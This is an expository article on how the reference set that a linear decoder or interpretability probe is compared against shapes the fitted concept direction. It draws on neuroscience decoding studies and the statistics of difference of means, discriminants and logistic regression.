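# How a linear concept direction depends on what it is compared with: controls from neural decoding and their use for interpretability probes

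## Linear decoders, probes and the inputs they are compared with

A linear decoder is a rule for reading a property of a stimulus from the activity of many cells. It multiplies each cell's response by a fixed weight, adds up the results, and compares the sum with a threshold. Neuroscientists use linear decoders to find out what information a brain region carries. Researchers who study AI models apply the same rule to the models' internal activity and call it a probe. In both fields, researchers fit the weights to examples with and without the property, and the examples without it can affect the weights as much as the examples with it.

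### From spike counts to a decoding axis

Suppose an experimenter records from 100 cells in a monkey's visual cortex while the animal looks at photographs, half of faces and half of houses. On each trial, the monkey sees one picture and the experimenter counts the spikes (the electrical pulses by which nerve cells signal) that each cell fires within a few tenths of a second. Each trial yields a list of 100 numbers. With only two cells, the two counts would be the coordinates of a point on a graph. With 100 cells, the counts are the coordinates of a point in a 100-dimensional space, where distances and angles work as usual. *Common population codes produce extremely nonlinear neural manifolds* describes this standard construction, with one dimension for each recorded neuron and one point for each time window. The face trials form one cloud of points and the house trials another.

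A linear decoder separates the clouds with a flat boundary. Its weights, one per cell, define a direction in the space, called the decoding axis. The weighted sum measures how far a trial lies along this axis. The decoder labels the trial "face" if the sum is above the threshold and "house" if it is below.

Suppose that, of the 100 cells, cell A fires an average of 12 spikes to a face and 4 to a house, cell B fires 5 to either, and cell C, which responds to straight edges, fires 2 to a face and 9 to a house. Subtracting the house averages from the face averages gives these three cells weights of +8, 0 and −7. Using only these cells, an average face scores 82 and an average house scores −31, so a threshold halfway between them, at 25.5, separates the two easily.

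This method is called the difference of means, and its axis runs from the average house response to the average face response. *Go/No-Go task engagement enhances population representation of target stimuli* describes the same method, including the midway threshold, for two classes of sound in auditory cortex, but calls it a "linear discriminant". That name more often refers to a version that adjusts the difference of means for how activity varies within each set, so that a cell whose count varies widely from trial to trial gets less weight, and cells that rise and fall together are not counted twice. Logistic regression turns the weighted sum into a probability that the picture shows a face, and picks the weights that make the known labels most probable. A support vector machine picks the boundary that leaves the widest gap to the nearest trials on either side, as far as the data allow. All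 of these methods produce one weight per cell and one threshold, but they can produce different axes from the same trials.

A decoder with 100 weights can fit chance patterns in the trials it was trained on, so experimenters test it on other trials. Meyers (2024), in *NeuroDecodeR*, describes the usual method, cross-validation. The experimenter splits the data into several parts, fits the decoder on all but one, and tests it on the part left out. The experimenter repeats this until every part has served as the test, then combines the results. How much this proves depends on which trials are left out. If the training data include another showing of a test photograph, the decoder can classify that photograph correctly even if it would fail on new photographs from the same category.

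Two experiments come close to the imaginary one. In *Fast Readout of Object Identity from Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex*, Hung, Kreiman and colleagues (2005) recorded from more than 300 sites in a late stage of the visual pathway while two monkeys viewed 77 pictures from eight groups. With 100 sites, a linear classifier assigned a single held-out presentation to the right group about 81% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. With 256 sites, it reached 94%. Training on 70% of the pictures and testing on the other 30% lowered performance only slightly.

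The nearer counterpart is a study in humans. In *Single neuron responses underlying face recognition in the human midfusiform face-selective cortex*, Quian Quiroga, Boscaglia and colleagues (2023) recorded 78 units (single cells, or small groups whose spikes could not be separated) in five epilepsy patients with electrodes on the underside of the temporal lobe. The patients saw 30 faces and 30 places, each 15 times. A linear classifier using the 43 units that responded to the pictures correctly distinguished faces from places on 91% of left-out trials. Training could include other trials of the tested picture, but the results were qualitatively similar when all of those trials were removed.

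### Concept set, reference population and reference set

In these experiments, the faces are the concept set, the inputs that show the concept. Houses are the reference population, the kind of non-concept input that the faces are compared with. The fifty or hundred house photographs the experimenter uses are a sample from that population, called the reference set or background set. A reference shift is a change of reference population, such as replacing the house photographs with photographs of clocks, and does not include drawing a new sample of houses.

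Both experiments decode faces, but they compare faces with different things. Hung and colleagues trained one classifier per group against all the other groups, so the weights for human faces had to separate them from toys, food, vehicles, monkey faces, body parts, box outlines, and cats and dogs. Quian Quiroga and colleagues compared faces only with places, because earlier studies of human brain activity commonly contrast the two and because familiar and unfamiliar examples of both are easy to find. Those are good reasons in a study of familiarity, but they have little to do with what a face detector would need to distinguish from faces.

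The same terms apply to AI models. A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, the state of a token is a list of numbers, one per unit and often thousands in all. That list is again a point in a space, and a probe is a linear decoder trained on such points. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing artificial neural networks*, treat the neural decoder and the probe as one tool, which began in neuroscience and was later brought to artificial networks by several groups. Probes now have uses beyond research. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks in Google's Gemini. Their simplest version takes a weighted sum at every token, averages these sums over the prompt and applies a threshold. *Same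 Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) lists further uses, including reading out truthfulness and detecting deception.

Non-concept inputs for probes come in great variety, since a researcher can write or generate almost any text.

- *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) pairs 243 texts that express a concept with 243 neutral ones, and fits both a difference of means and a logistic probe to the same activations.
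- In *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) the negatives are mostly sentences close in meaning that lack the concept, but for some concepts they are passages from the opposite pole, and an antonym still expresses the concept in a way.
- Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, start from correct programs and failing attempts at the same task. The two can also differ in variable names or in the use of a loop, and the difference of means keeps every such systematic difference along with correctness.
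- A concept activation vector is a probe direction that separates concept examples from random or contrasting ones, so the name alone leaves the reference population open.

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, found that a new sample of test items left a difference-of-means direction almost unchanged, while a reference shift, made by rewording the two kinds of prompt, rotated it by a large angle.

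### Decoding axes and encoding axes

Some of the strongest neural evidence on shifting axes concerns the axes of encoding models, which predict activity from properties of the stimulus, whereas decoders predict a property of the stimulus from activity. Ivanova and colleagues explain why the two methods answer different questions. A decoder shows whether a feature can be predicted from the activity, whatever else the activity reflects, while an encoding model shows how much of the activity the feature accounts for.

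For example, in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026) passed pictures through AlexNet, an image-recognition network, and reduced its description of each picture to 60 numbers. For every cell, they found the 60 weights that best predicted its response as a weighted sum of those numbers. The weights form the cell's encoding axis (their "preferred axis"), which points from pictures that drive the cell weakly to pictures that drive it strongly. *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe* reports similar axes in people, for roughly four in ten of the channels in the fusiform gyrus, the region where the face and place recordings were made.

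In the running example, the decoding axis has 100 entries, one per cell, and there is one axis for the whole population. Each cell has its own encoding axis, which, if defined as in Shi and colleagues, has 60 entries, one per picture feature. An encoding axis does not need a reference set, because an experimenter can fit it to faces alone, using how the cell's response changes from one face to the next, or to objects alone. Shi and colleagues did both and got different axes from the same cells.

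That result relates only indirectly to decoding axes. A cell's ranking of individual faces may change completely while its average response to faces stays well above its average response to houses, so the difference of means between faces and houses need not change.

### What one accuracy figure may support

The 91% figure for faces against places can serve as evidence for three claims of different strength. The weakest, a separation claim, is that the activity of these units separates faces from this set of places. A stronger detection claim is that one direction distinguishes faces from any ordinary input, such as a place, a hand, a clock or a plate of food. A representation claim is that the brain region or model itself represents "face" along that direction, which is a claim about the system rather than the experimenter's classifier.

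Quian Quiroga and colleagues infer from their decoding results that "face detection" takes place in the region. But the classifier behind the 91% only distinguished faces from places, so that result alone doesn't show that faces can be distinguished from other things. The evidence that the recorded regions respond more to faces than to other things comes from separate experiments, in which the brain scans used 188 pictures of assorted objects.

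Accuracy alone cannot settle which claim holds. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, illustrates this with two scores for restaurant reviews. The first is 1 if the reviewer liked the service and 0 otherwise. The second adds half a point to the first if the reviewer liked the food. Both rank every review with good service above every review with bad service, so both look perfect, but only the first measures service alone. High accuracy is also easy to reach in trained models. In *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026), linear probes on one trained language model reached a median accuracy of about 0.998 or more, with at least 145 of 164 concepts at 0.99 or above. Accuracies this close to 1 hardly distinguish one concept from another. *Excess Separability* (2026) takes from the literature on probes the rule that an accuracy is meaningful only relative to a declared control.

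A claim that a decoder detects a concept needs a measure of false alarms. This is usually specificity, the share of inputs without the concept that the decoder correctly leaves unflagged, measured on a stated population. Kramár and colleagues measure false alarms separately on harmless material such as user traffic, on "hard negatives" that resemble attacks, and on long inputs. A decoder with good specificity on everyday traffic may still raise many false alarms on the harder cases, because requests for help defending a computer system look much like requests for help attacking one.

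Good detection is also not enough to support a claim about representation. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, distinguish two meanings of a feature's direction. One is the direction perpendicular to the boundary that best separates the classes. The other is the direction in which the activity would have to be pushed for the model to treat the feature as having the opposite value. The two can differ when other features overlap with the feature being studied. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, likewise distinguish between a system forming a representation and using it. They argue that even the more modest claim that a feature is linearly represented has a definite meaning only for a stated model, layer, feature and set of evaluation inputs.

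One of their examples shows how much a probe's accuracy can depend on the classes it contrasts. In a small model trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes classified stones as black or white with 62–75% accuracy, but classified stones on the same boards as the current player's or the opponent's with 99% accuracy.

Changing the reference population does not refute a claim of separation, because the claim is only about the original population. For example, if activity separates faces from houses, results with apples cannot change that. Results with new pictures of houses could show that the claim is wrong, so decoders need to be tested on pictures left out of training.

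The claim that the decoder detects faces can fail when the input is neither a face nor a house. Suppose that an apple draws 8 spikes from cell A, 1 from cell B and 2 from cell C. With the weights from faces and houses, it scores 50, well above the threshold of 25.5, so the decoder classifies it as a face. Using cell B's response could have prevented the mistake, since the cell fires 5 spikes to a face and 1 to an apple. But it responds equally to faces and houses, so it received a weight of zero.

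Fitting the decoder to faces and apples instead gives weights of +4, +4 and 0. The new axis lies about 58 degrees from the old one, although the faces are the same. This threatens the representation claim, because if the cells represent "face" along one particular direction, at most one of these axes can be that direction. An experimenter who had tried only one background would not have seen the discrepancy. Good detection on an unfamiliar background would not remove the doubt. The decoder fitted to faces and apples also rejects the average house, which scores 36 against the new threshold of 52, even though fitting to houses gives a different axis. But the difference between the axes does not show that the cells lack a direction for faces, since both axes may be poor estimates of it.

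## How the reference population enters the direction

When apples replaced houses as the reference in the face example, the weights changed from (+8, 0, −7) to (+4, +4, 0). The change, (−4, +4, +7), is the average response to a house minus the average response to an apple, so it does not depend on the faces. Every common method of fitting a linear decoder depends on the reference population. The difference of means uses only the population's average, the linear discriminant also uses its spread, and logistic regression uses the whole shape of its distribution.

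### Difference of means and linear discriminant

Let m_C be the average activity over the concept set and m_R the average over the reference set, each a list with one number per cell. The difference of means is

w = m_C − m_R

A second reference population with average m_R′ gives

m_C − m_R′ = (m_C − m_R) + (m_R − m_R′)

so a reference shift adds the gap between the two reference averages to the old direction. How much this turns the axis depends on the distances. If the concept average lies 100 units from the old reference average, and the two reference averages lie 5 units apart, the axis turns by at most 3 degrees. If the concept lies only 10 units away, the same shift can turn the axis by 30 degrees.

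The linear discriminant also uses the covariance matrix S, a table of how much each cell's response varies within a set and how much each pair of cells varies together. A good decoder's scores differ a lot between the sets and little within them. The method therefore picks the w that maximizes

(w · (m_C − m_R))² / (w · Sw)

which is the squared gap between the two average scores, divided by the variance of the scores within a set. At the maximum, Sw has to point along m_C − m_R, and so, up to length,

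w = S⁻¹(m_C − m_R)

where S⁻¹ is the inverse of S.

The reference population enters this formula twice, because S also depends on it. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, define S as the weighted average (1 − π)S_R + πS_C, where S_R and S_C are the covariances within the reference and concept sets, and π is the share of concept examples. If reference inputs far outnumber concept inputs, S is nearly S_R. In a two-cell example of this case, the concept average exceeds the reference average by 2 in each cell. If the two cells vary equally and independently among the reference inputs, the discriminant points along (1, 1). With another reference population that has the same average but four times the variance in the second cell, the discriminant points along (4, 1), 31 degrees away, although the difference of means is the same.

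A layer of an AI model may have thousands of units while the researcher has only a few hundred examples, in which case S has no inverse. Sadeghi and Becker add a constant λ to every variance, which gives (S + λI)⁻¹(m_C − m_R), where I is the identity matrix. A large λ gives approximately the difference-of-means direction, and a small one applies nearly the full correction. They tested the full range of λ on truthfulness and sentiment in three language models. The best probes, with λ near the average variance per unit, ranked a random concept text above a random non-concept text 96–98% of the time, compared with 60–89% for the difference of means. This is a good reason to use the correction, even though it makes the direction depend on the reference population in a second way.

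### One concept and two references

The choice of reference can change the direction substantially. In a small example, two cells have average responses of (2, 2) to a concept, (0, 0) to reference A and (0, 2) to reference B. In all three groups, activity is normally distributed, each cell has variance 1, and the correlation between the cells is 0.5. On average, the first cell responds more to the concept than to either reference, while the second responds more to the concept than to A but equally to the concept and B.

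With these values, S⁻¹ has 4/3 on the diagonal and −2/3 off it. Against A, the gap between averages is (2, 2), and the discriminant is (4/3, 4/3), the same direction as (1, 1). Against B, the gap is (2, 0), and the discriminant is (8/3, −4/3), the same direction as (2, −1). The second cell gets a negative weight here, even though its average response is the same to the concept and to B, because its fluctuations partly match those of the first cell and subtracting its response removes noise.

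The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. For (1, 1) and (2, −1) it is 1/√10, or 0.32, an angle of 72 degrees.

This cannot be seen from accuracy. The first decoder's scores average 4 for concept inputs and 0 for A inputs, with a standard deviation of √3, or about 1.73, within each group. The threshold is halfway between the averages, at 2, so each average lies 1.15 standard deviations from it, and the decoder classifies 87.6% of inputs correctly. The second decoder's scores average 2 for concept inputs and −2 for B inputs, with the same standard deviation, so its accuracy is also 87.6%.

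Each decoder fails on the reference it was not trained on. The first gives the average B input a score of 2, exactly its threshold, and flags half of B as showing the concept. The second gives the average A input a score of 0, also exactly its threshold, and flags half of A.

| Reference used in training | Direction | Concept inputs flagged | A inputs flagged | B inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
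| A | (1, 1) | 87.6% | 12.4% | 50% |
| B | (2, −1) | 87.6% | 50% | 12.4% |
| A and B in equal parts | (1, 0) | 84.1% | 15.9% | 15.9% |

Training on both references in equal parts moves the reference average to (0, 1) and the gap to (2, 1). The discriminant is then (2, 0), which gives the second cell no weight. The direction is the same whether the experimenter computes the covariance within A and B separately or treats them as one broad set. With a threshold of 1, the decoder is 84.1% accurate against each reference. Compared with a decoder trained on only one reference, it is 3.5 points less accurate on that reference and 34 points more accurate on the other.

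The mixed decoder can still be relied on to reject only the reference populations it was trained on. A third reference population with average (2, 0) gets the same average score as the concept, and the decoder flags 84.1% of it as the concept.

In this example, the difference of means depends less on the reference than the discriminant does. It gives (1, 1) against A and (1, 0) against B, which are 45 degrees apart. The direction fitted to B also happens to work on A, flagging only 15.9% of it. But the direction fitted to A is identical to the discriminant and flags half of B. Leaving out the covariance removes part of the dependence on the reference but lowers accuracy against B by 3.5 points.

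### When the direction stays the same

The difference of means keeps its direction if the new reference average lies on the straight line through the old reference average m_R and the concept average m_C, on the same side of m_C as m_R. The same condition applies to the linear discriminant if the covariance does not change. If the covariance changes from S to S′, the discriminant keeps its direction only when m_C minus the new reference average points along S′S⁻¹(m_C − m_R), and there is little reason to expect that of two arbitrary populations.

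A decoder can perform worse on a new reference population even when training on that population gives the same direction. For example, a population with average (1, 1) lies on the line between A and the concept, so training on it gives the direction (1, 1) again. But the average input from this population scores 2 on the decoder trained on A, and that decoder flags half of the population because the threshold is wrong for it.

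A decoder can also work on a reference it was not fitted to. The face decoder fitted with apples as the reference still rejected the average house. A decoder's false-alarm rate stays the same on a new reference if its scores have the same distribution there as on the old one, even if the activity differs in other ways. The scores of A and B along (1, 0) meet this condition.

### Logistic regression with unlimited reference examples

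Logistic regression has no formula that gives the weights directly, so a computer finds them by repeated adjustment. The result has a simple description, though, when reference inputs vastly outnumber concept inputs. This is common for probes, because labeled examples of a concept are scarce while random text or images are easy to collect. Owen (2007), in *Infinitely Imbalanced Logistic Regression*, worked out what happens when the number of concept examples, n, stays fixed while the number of reference examples, N, grows without limit.

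The model predicts that an input with activity x shows the concept with probability e^(α + β·x) / (1 + e^(α + β·x)), where β is the list of weights and α sets the threshold. As N grows, the concept becomes rarer in the data, so α falls roughly as −log N, while the weights usually converge to a finite limit.

The limit follows from two conditions that hold at the best fit. The predicted probabilities must add up to the number of concept examples, and the average activity weighted by those probabilities must agree with the average over the concept examples. Once the concept is very rare, every predicted probability is tiny and nearly equal to e^(α + β·x), and the few concept examples contribute almost nothing to the sums. What remains is a condition on the reference population alone:

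m_C = (average of x e^(β·x) over the reference) / (average of e^(β·x) over the reference)

Each reference input gets a weight that grows exponentially with its score, and β is chosen so that the reweighted reference population has the same average as the concept set. Statisticians call this reweighting an exponential tilt. For reference A in the example above, β is (4/3, 4/3), so a reference input at (1, 1) gets about 14 times the weight of one at (0, 0).

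If the reference distribution is Gaussian, that is, normal in all its dimensions at once, tilting it by β moves its average by S_Rβ and leaves its shape alone. The average has to move from m_R to m_C, so

β = S_R⁻¹(m_C − m_R)

This resembles the linear discriminant, but uses only the reference's covariance. The concept set need not be Gaussian or share that covariance, because only its average affects the direction. Owen tested this on measurements of 29,812 chemical compounds, of which 608 were active against a drug target. Replacing the active compounds with a single point at their average barely changed the ranking of compounds, and the old and new scores had a correlation above 0.999. So when a concept is rare, a logistic probe uses the full distribution of the reference but little more than the average of the concept examples.

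The formula can be a good approximation even with a moderate number of reference examples. Owen used a one-dimensional normal reference distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 and a single concept example at 1, for which the formula gives a weight of 1. The fitted weight was 1.57 with 10 reference examples, 1.07 with 100 and 1.01 with 1,000.

The result holds only if the reference distribution does not produce extreme values too often and surrounds the concept average, meaning that in every direction some fixed share of reference inputs lies beyond that average. When Owen replaced the normal distribution with a Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values too often, the weight shrank toward zero. When the reference values were spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the concept average was 1.25, the weight kept growing, from 2.85 at N = 10 to 9.54 at N = 100,000, because no reweighting of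 the reference values can bring their average to 1.25.

Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, apply Owen's setting to probes. They say that the surrounding condition generally holds in practice, and illustrate this with a two-dimensional plot of activations for records of people. But a point that looks surrounded in two dimensions can still lie outside the cloud in a third. There is also some reason to doubt that the condition holds when a probe separates a concept from its background without error.

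Their appendix also provides a check on Owen's limit. They study the version of logistic regression that researchers normally use, which includes a penalty of strength λ on large weights. In the limit, the reweighted reference average stops short of the concept average:

reweighted reference average = m_C − (λ/n)β

Setting λ to zero gives Owen's condition. With a penalty, the weights stay finite even if the reference does not surround the concept. For a Gaussian reference, the condition gives

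β = (S_R + (λ/n)I)⁻¹(m_C − m_R)

which has the same form as the family of directions in Sadeghi and Becker. A strong penalty moves a logistic probe toward the difference of means. Two laboratories with the same data and different penalties can therefore report different directions.

Exponential weights matter most when the background is a mixture. Owen gives the condition for a reference made of several Gaussian groups, and for equal parts of A and B its solution is (2, 0), which agrees with the discriminant. B is harder to tell from the concept than A is, since the direction suited to A places B only halfway between A and the concept. When 90% of the reference inputs come from A and 10% from B, reweighting raises B's share to 27%, and the solution is about (1.70, 0.61), which is 20 degrees from (1, 0). A linear discriminant that uses the covariance within each group is 36 degrees from (1,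 0), so it stays closer to the direction for A alone. The direction of a logistic probe trained on "random" text may thus depend heavily on the minority of texts that resemble the concept, and two random collections that differ only in this minority can give different probes.

It also follows from the tilt that a logistic direction does not change under some reference shifts. If the shift only reweights inputs by an exponential function of their score on the existing probe, the new solution is the old one multiplied by a constant. The direction is preserved when this constant is positive, which holds as long as the shift does not move the reference average to or past the concept average. For a Gaussian reference, such a shift moves the average along the line toward or away from the concept, as with the discriminant.

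### More examples of the same kind

The fitted direction also depends on which reference inputs happen to be in the sample. Wenkmann and Garreau ask how fast this kind of variation disappears. They hold the n concept examples fixed and draw N reference examples independently from one distribution, F₀. Let β_N be the fitted weights and β_∞ their limit. Their theorem states that, as N grows, the distribution of

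√N (β_N − β_∞)

approaches a normal distribution with mean zero and a fixed covariance matrix Σ. The proof assumes that the reference surrounds the concept average, that F₀ rarely produces extreme values, and that the weights and the suitably scaled threshold settle down as N grows. Under a further technical condition, the covariance of the weights is close to Σ/N. Ten times as many reference examples cut the variance to a tenth, and the typical error to about a third.

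For the difference of means, the concept average is fixed, so all the variation comes from the average of N independent reference examples. The variances of the weights therefore add up to exactly trace(S_R)/N, where the trace is the sum of the variances of the individual cells.

Wenkmann and Garreau tested the rate on images, tables, text, and images paired with text, with N between 10 and 300. At each N they fitted 50 concept activation vectors to different random samples and summed the variances of the weights, and they repeated this ten times. The total variance fell approximately as 1/N in every type of data, and the fit was best for the difference of means. For a classifier related to the support vector machine, trained on activations from a model that predicts income, the fitted curve for the concept "female" was 1.41/N + 0.606. Beyond a few dozen examples, almost all of the fitted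 variance comes from the constant 0.606, which the theorem does not predict.

They also report that a large N is less helpful for the TCAV score (from "testing with concept activation vectors"), a popular use of these vectors. The score is the share of a class's inputs for which a small push along the vector would raise the model's output for that class. If an input's response to the push is close to zero, a tiny change in the vector can reverse the sign of that response, so the variance of the score often levels off as N grows. They recommend averaging several runs with moderate N to get a stable score, and using the difference of means with N as large as possible to get a stable direction.

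All of these results concern one fixed F₀. If the reference population changes, the theorem holds again, with a different limit β_∞. Suppose that a researcher estimates the difference of means from N examples of reference A, but needs the direction against reference B. The average squared distance between the estimate and the desired vector is

|m_A − m_B|² + trace(S_A)/N

In the two-cell example this is 4 + 2/N, or 4.04 with 50 reference examples and 4.0004 with 5,000. More examples reduce sampling variance but not reference shift. Averaging the directions from many separate samples of A doesn't remove the shift either, because they all scatter around the same limit. A narrow error bar from repeated sampling of A can therefore make the direction look more settled than it is. Wenkmann and Garreau treat their question as separate from the choice of dataset, which earlier work had found can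 change the vector for a given concept considerably.

A direction computed against "random" examples still depends on the population they are drawn from. In the standard procedure that Wenkmann and Garreau analyze, that population is the model's training data. For an image classifier, this may be a collection with many dog breeds and few documents, and the resulting vector describes how the concept differs from the average of that collection.

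### Weights and activation patterns

A decoder's weights don't reliably show which cells respond to the concept, as the second cell's weight of −1 against B showed. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) explain why and offer a remedy in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. They distinguish a filter, the set of weights used to extract a signal from the recordings, from an activation pattern, which describes how strongly the signal appears in each recording channel. A filter's weights both amplify the signal and cancel everything else, so a weight alone doesn't show which of these purposes it serves.

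In their simplest example, one channel records the signal of interest plus the heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal exactly. The weights are 1 and −1, equal in size even though the second channel contains none of the signal. The pattern is (1, 0).

In a second example, two conditions have averages of (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so only the first channel's average differs between them. The channels have variances of 1.02 and 0.15 and a covariance of −0.30. The best linear classifier has weights proportional to (1, 2), so the uninformative channel gets twice the weight of the informative one. This weighting improves classification, since the classifier's score has a correlation of 0.92 with the condition, compared with 0.83 for the first channel alone.

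Haufe and colleagues show that, for a single decoder with weights w, multiplying by the covariance of all the data, S_all, recovers the pattern up to length:

a = S_all w

S_all includes the variation both within and between the two sets. In the second example, the calculation turns (1, 2) back into (1, 0).

The conversion might seem to offer a way out of the dependence on the reference, since it undoes the correction for covariance. It does so only in part. If d is the gap m_C − m_R, the covariance of all the data is S + π(1 − π)dd^T, where dd^T is the table of products of the entries of d. Applying it to the discriminant S⁻¹d gives

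S_all S⁻¹d = (1 + π(1 − π) d·S⁻¹d) d

The expression in brackets is a positive number, so the result points along d. Sadeghi and Becker give this equation for language models. The conversion removes S but leaves m_R, because the pattern of a discriminant is the difference of means.

In the two-cell example, the weights (1, 1) against A become the pattern (1, 1), and the weights (2, −1) against B become (1, 0). The angle between the two vectors falls from 72 degrees to 45. The patterns are easier to read than the weights, since the second cell now has an entry of zero against B. But the second cell responds to the concept only in the comparison with A, so someone who sees only one of the patterns will draw a conclusion about that cell that holds for only one comparison.

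Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, applied the same idea to concept activation vectors. They regress each unit's activity on the concept label, which with two labels again gives the difference of means. To test this, they added artificial concepts to images, such as a printed timestamp on photographs of skin lesions, and measured how adding the concept changed the network's activity on the same image. The difference of means was closer to this change than the weights of a support vector machine were at all 13 convolutional layers of an image classifier and on all three artificial datasets, even though the support vector machine separated the two sets better.

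This is good evidence against interpreting weights as concept directions, but it does not show that the difference of means is independent of the reference population. Pahde and colleagues explain the advantage of the difference of means with a toy model in which the unrelated variation has the same distribution in both sets, so subtracting one average from the other cancels it. If the non-concept images also differ on average from the concept images in brightness or lesion type, the difference of means includes those differences.

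The choice of method can affect the direction as much as the choice of reference. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave the language model Llama-3.1-8B contradictory instructions from the developer and the user, and used its activity just before the answer to predict whose instruction it would follow. They fitted a difference of means, a linear discriminant and a logistic regression to the same two sets. At their best layers, the three methods were 81%, 97% and 92% accurate, respectively, but their directions differed. Averaged over layers, the difference of means had an absolute cosine of 0.02 with the discriminant and 0.07 with the logistic direction, while the absolute cosine between the discriminant and the logistic direction was 0.30.

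Angles this large are possible because S⁻¹ magnifies directions in which activity hardly varies. It can never turn the difference of means by 90 degrees, but it can come arbitrarily close if activity varies much more along some directions than others. A low cosine between two published directions for a concept can therefore be attributed to the reference populations only if the method and its settings were the same.

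### Subtracting the mean pattern

Some analyses use a reference without training a decoder. Functional magnetic resonance imaging measures blood oxygen in thousands of small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. Some voxels give a strong signal whatever the person sees, which makes the patterns for faces and houses look alike for reasons unrelated to either category. To remove this shared signal, many researchers subtract each voxel's average response over all conditions, which serves as the reference.

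Garrido, Vaziri-Pashkam and colleagues (2013), in *The consequences of subtracting the mean pattern in fMRI multivariate correlation analyses*, simulated the effect of this subtraction by generating responses of 100 voxels to faces and houses in two halves of an experiment. The face patterns in the two halves correlated at 0.7. All other correlations, including the one between the two house patterns, were 0.3, to represent a pattern common to faces and houses. Only faces, therefore, had a reliable pattern of their own.

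After the subtraction in each half, the two conditions average to zero at every voxel, so the response to houses is exactly the response to faces with the sign reversed. Across the two halves, faces correlate with faces just as strongly as houses do with houses, and faces correlate negatively with houses. If the original patterns all have the same variance, the correlations are about 0.29 within a category and −0.29 between categories. The subtraction therefore makes houses seem to have a reliable pattern of their own, and makes faces and houses seem to evoke opposite activity.

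The reason is that the average over all conditions contains more than the common part. It also contains a share of what is specific to each condition. With n conditions whose average patterns are m₁ to m_n, the subtraction turns m₁ into

m₁ − (m₁ + … + m_n)/n = ((n − 1)/n) × (m₁ − average of the other conditions)

Subtracting the mean pattern across conditions gives each condition a new pattern that points in the same direction as the difference between its original pattern and the equally weighted mean of all the others. Only the length differs. The new patterns always add up to zero, so some of them must point away from one another. If they are equally long, their average pairwise cosine is −1/(n − 1), regardless of the brain's responses. Garrido and colleagues accept the subtraction when the only question is whether two conditions can be told apart, because it does not change that conclusion.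 They reject using it to show that a signal is specific to one condition, and mostly advise leaving the data as they are.

The harm comes from using the centered pattern itself as a direction. Centering alone does not cause it, because subtracting the same vector from every concept and reference input before fitting a decoder shifts m_C and m_R equally and leaves their difference unchanged.

Concept vectors for language models can involve the same step. A researcher collects texts for several concepts, averages the model's activity for each concept, and subtracts the average over all the concepts to remove what every text has in common. By the formula above, the vector for joy then compares joy with the other concepts on the list. If the average activity is (2, 2) for joy, (0, 0) for anger and (0, 2) for calm, the centered vector for joy points along (2, 1). It would point along (1, 1) if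 the list left out calm, and along (1, 0) if it left out anger.

With two groups, centering and the difference of means give the same direction. Sadeghi and Becker's direction for "unknown" is an example. They asked three language models 4,000 factual questions, took six answers to each, and counted a question as unknown if none of the six was correct. Their direction is the average activity on the unknown questions minus the average on the rest. Subtracting the average over all 4,000 questions instead would give a shorter vector in the same direction. The centered vector for "known" would point in exactly the opposite direction, as with the houses and faces in the simulation.

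The direction depends on which questions end up in each group. The models often declined to answer, and questions on which they declined and gave no correct answer among the six made up 68–92% of the unknown group. Sadeghi and Becker therefore describe the direction as mainly separating questions a model will decline from questions it will answer correctly. Centering would not have changed this, since it uses the same two averages.

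## Neural recordings in which the axis changed with the stimulus set

In the two-cell examples, a new reference population rotated the decoding axis even though the cells had not changed. Brain recordings raise another possibility, that a cell may follow one rule for faces and another for everything else. The encoding axis would then differ between stimuli even with unlimited data and an ideal fitting method. The most direct evidence comes from face cells, which respond more to faces than to other things. In macaques, they cluster in small regions of the inferotemporal cortex called face patches. Neuroscientists have long disagreed about whether these cells have a code of their own.

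### One code for all objects or a special code for faces

On the face-specific view, the brain first decides whether a picture shows a face, and only faces go on to a detailed analysis of their features. This fits what Freiwald, Tsao and Livingstone (2009), in *A face feature space in the macaque temporal lobe*, found in the middle face patch. Cells there detected particular combinations of face parts, and a cell's firing usually rose or fell steadily as a facial feature went from one extreme to the other. *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* gives the equation that later work used for such cells:

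r = c · f + c₀

Here r is the cell's response, f is a list of numbers describing the face, c is the cell's encoding axis and c₀ is a constant. Some entries of f record the positions of landmarks such as the eyes and mouth, and the others describe the face's surface. An object such as a clock has no facial landmarks, so an axis in these coordinates applies only to faces, regardless of how the cell responds when the monkey sees a clock.

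The general view replaces f with features from an image-recognition network, which can be computed for any picture. Each face cell then has a single axis in a space that all objects share, and this axis points toward the region where faces lie. Pictures of faces and pictures of chairs should therefore yield the same axis. Kasper Vinken and colleagues defended this view in *The neural code for "face cells" is not face-specific* (2023). According to the summary in *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* (Sharma, Vinken and colleagues, 2024), their central result is that features of non-face objects predict how strongly a cell prefers faces.

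Sharma and colleagues then applied the same approach to objects in which people see a face. They fitted weights to predict each recording site's response to a picture from the features of a network trained to classify objects. The fit used only 40 non-face objects and 100 ordinary objects without an illusory face. From these weights they predicted how much more each site would respond to face-like objects than to ordinary ones. Across sites, the predicted and measured preferences correlated at 0.71 in central inferotemporal cortex (171 sites) and 0.76 in the anterior part (95 sites). The predictions also correlated with the sites' measured preference for real faces, at 0.68 and 0.56 respectively.

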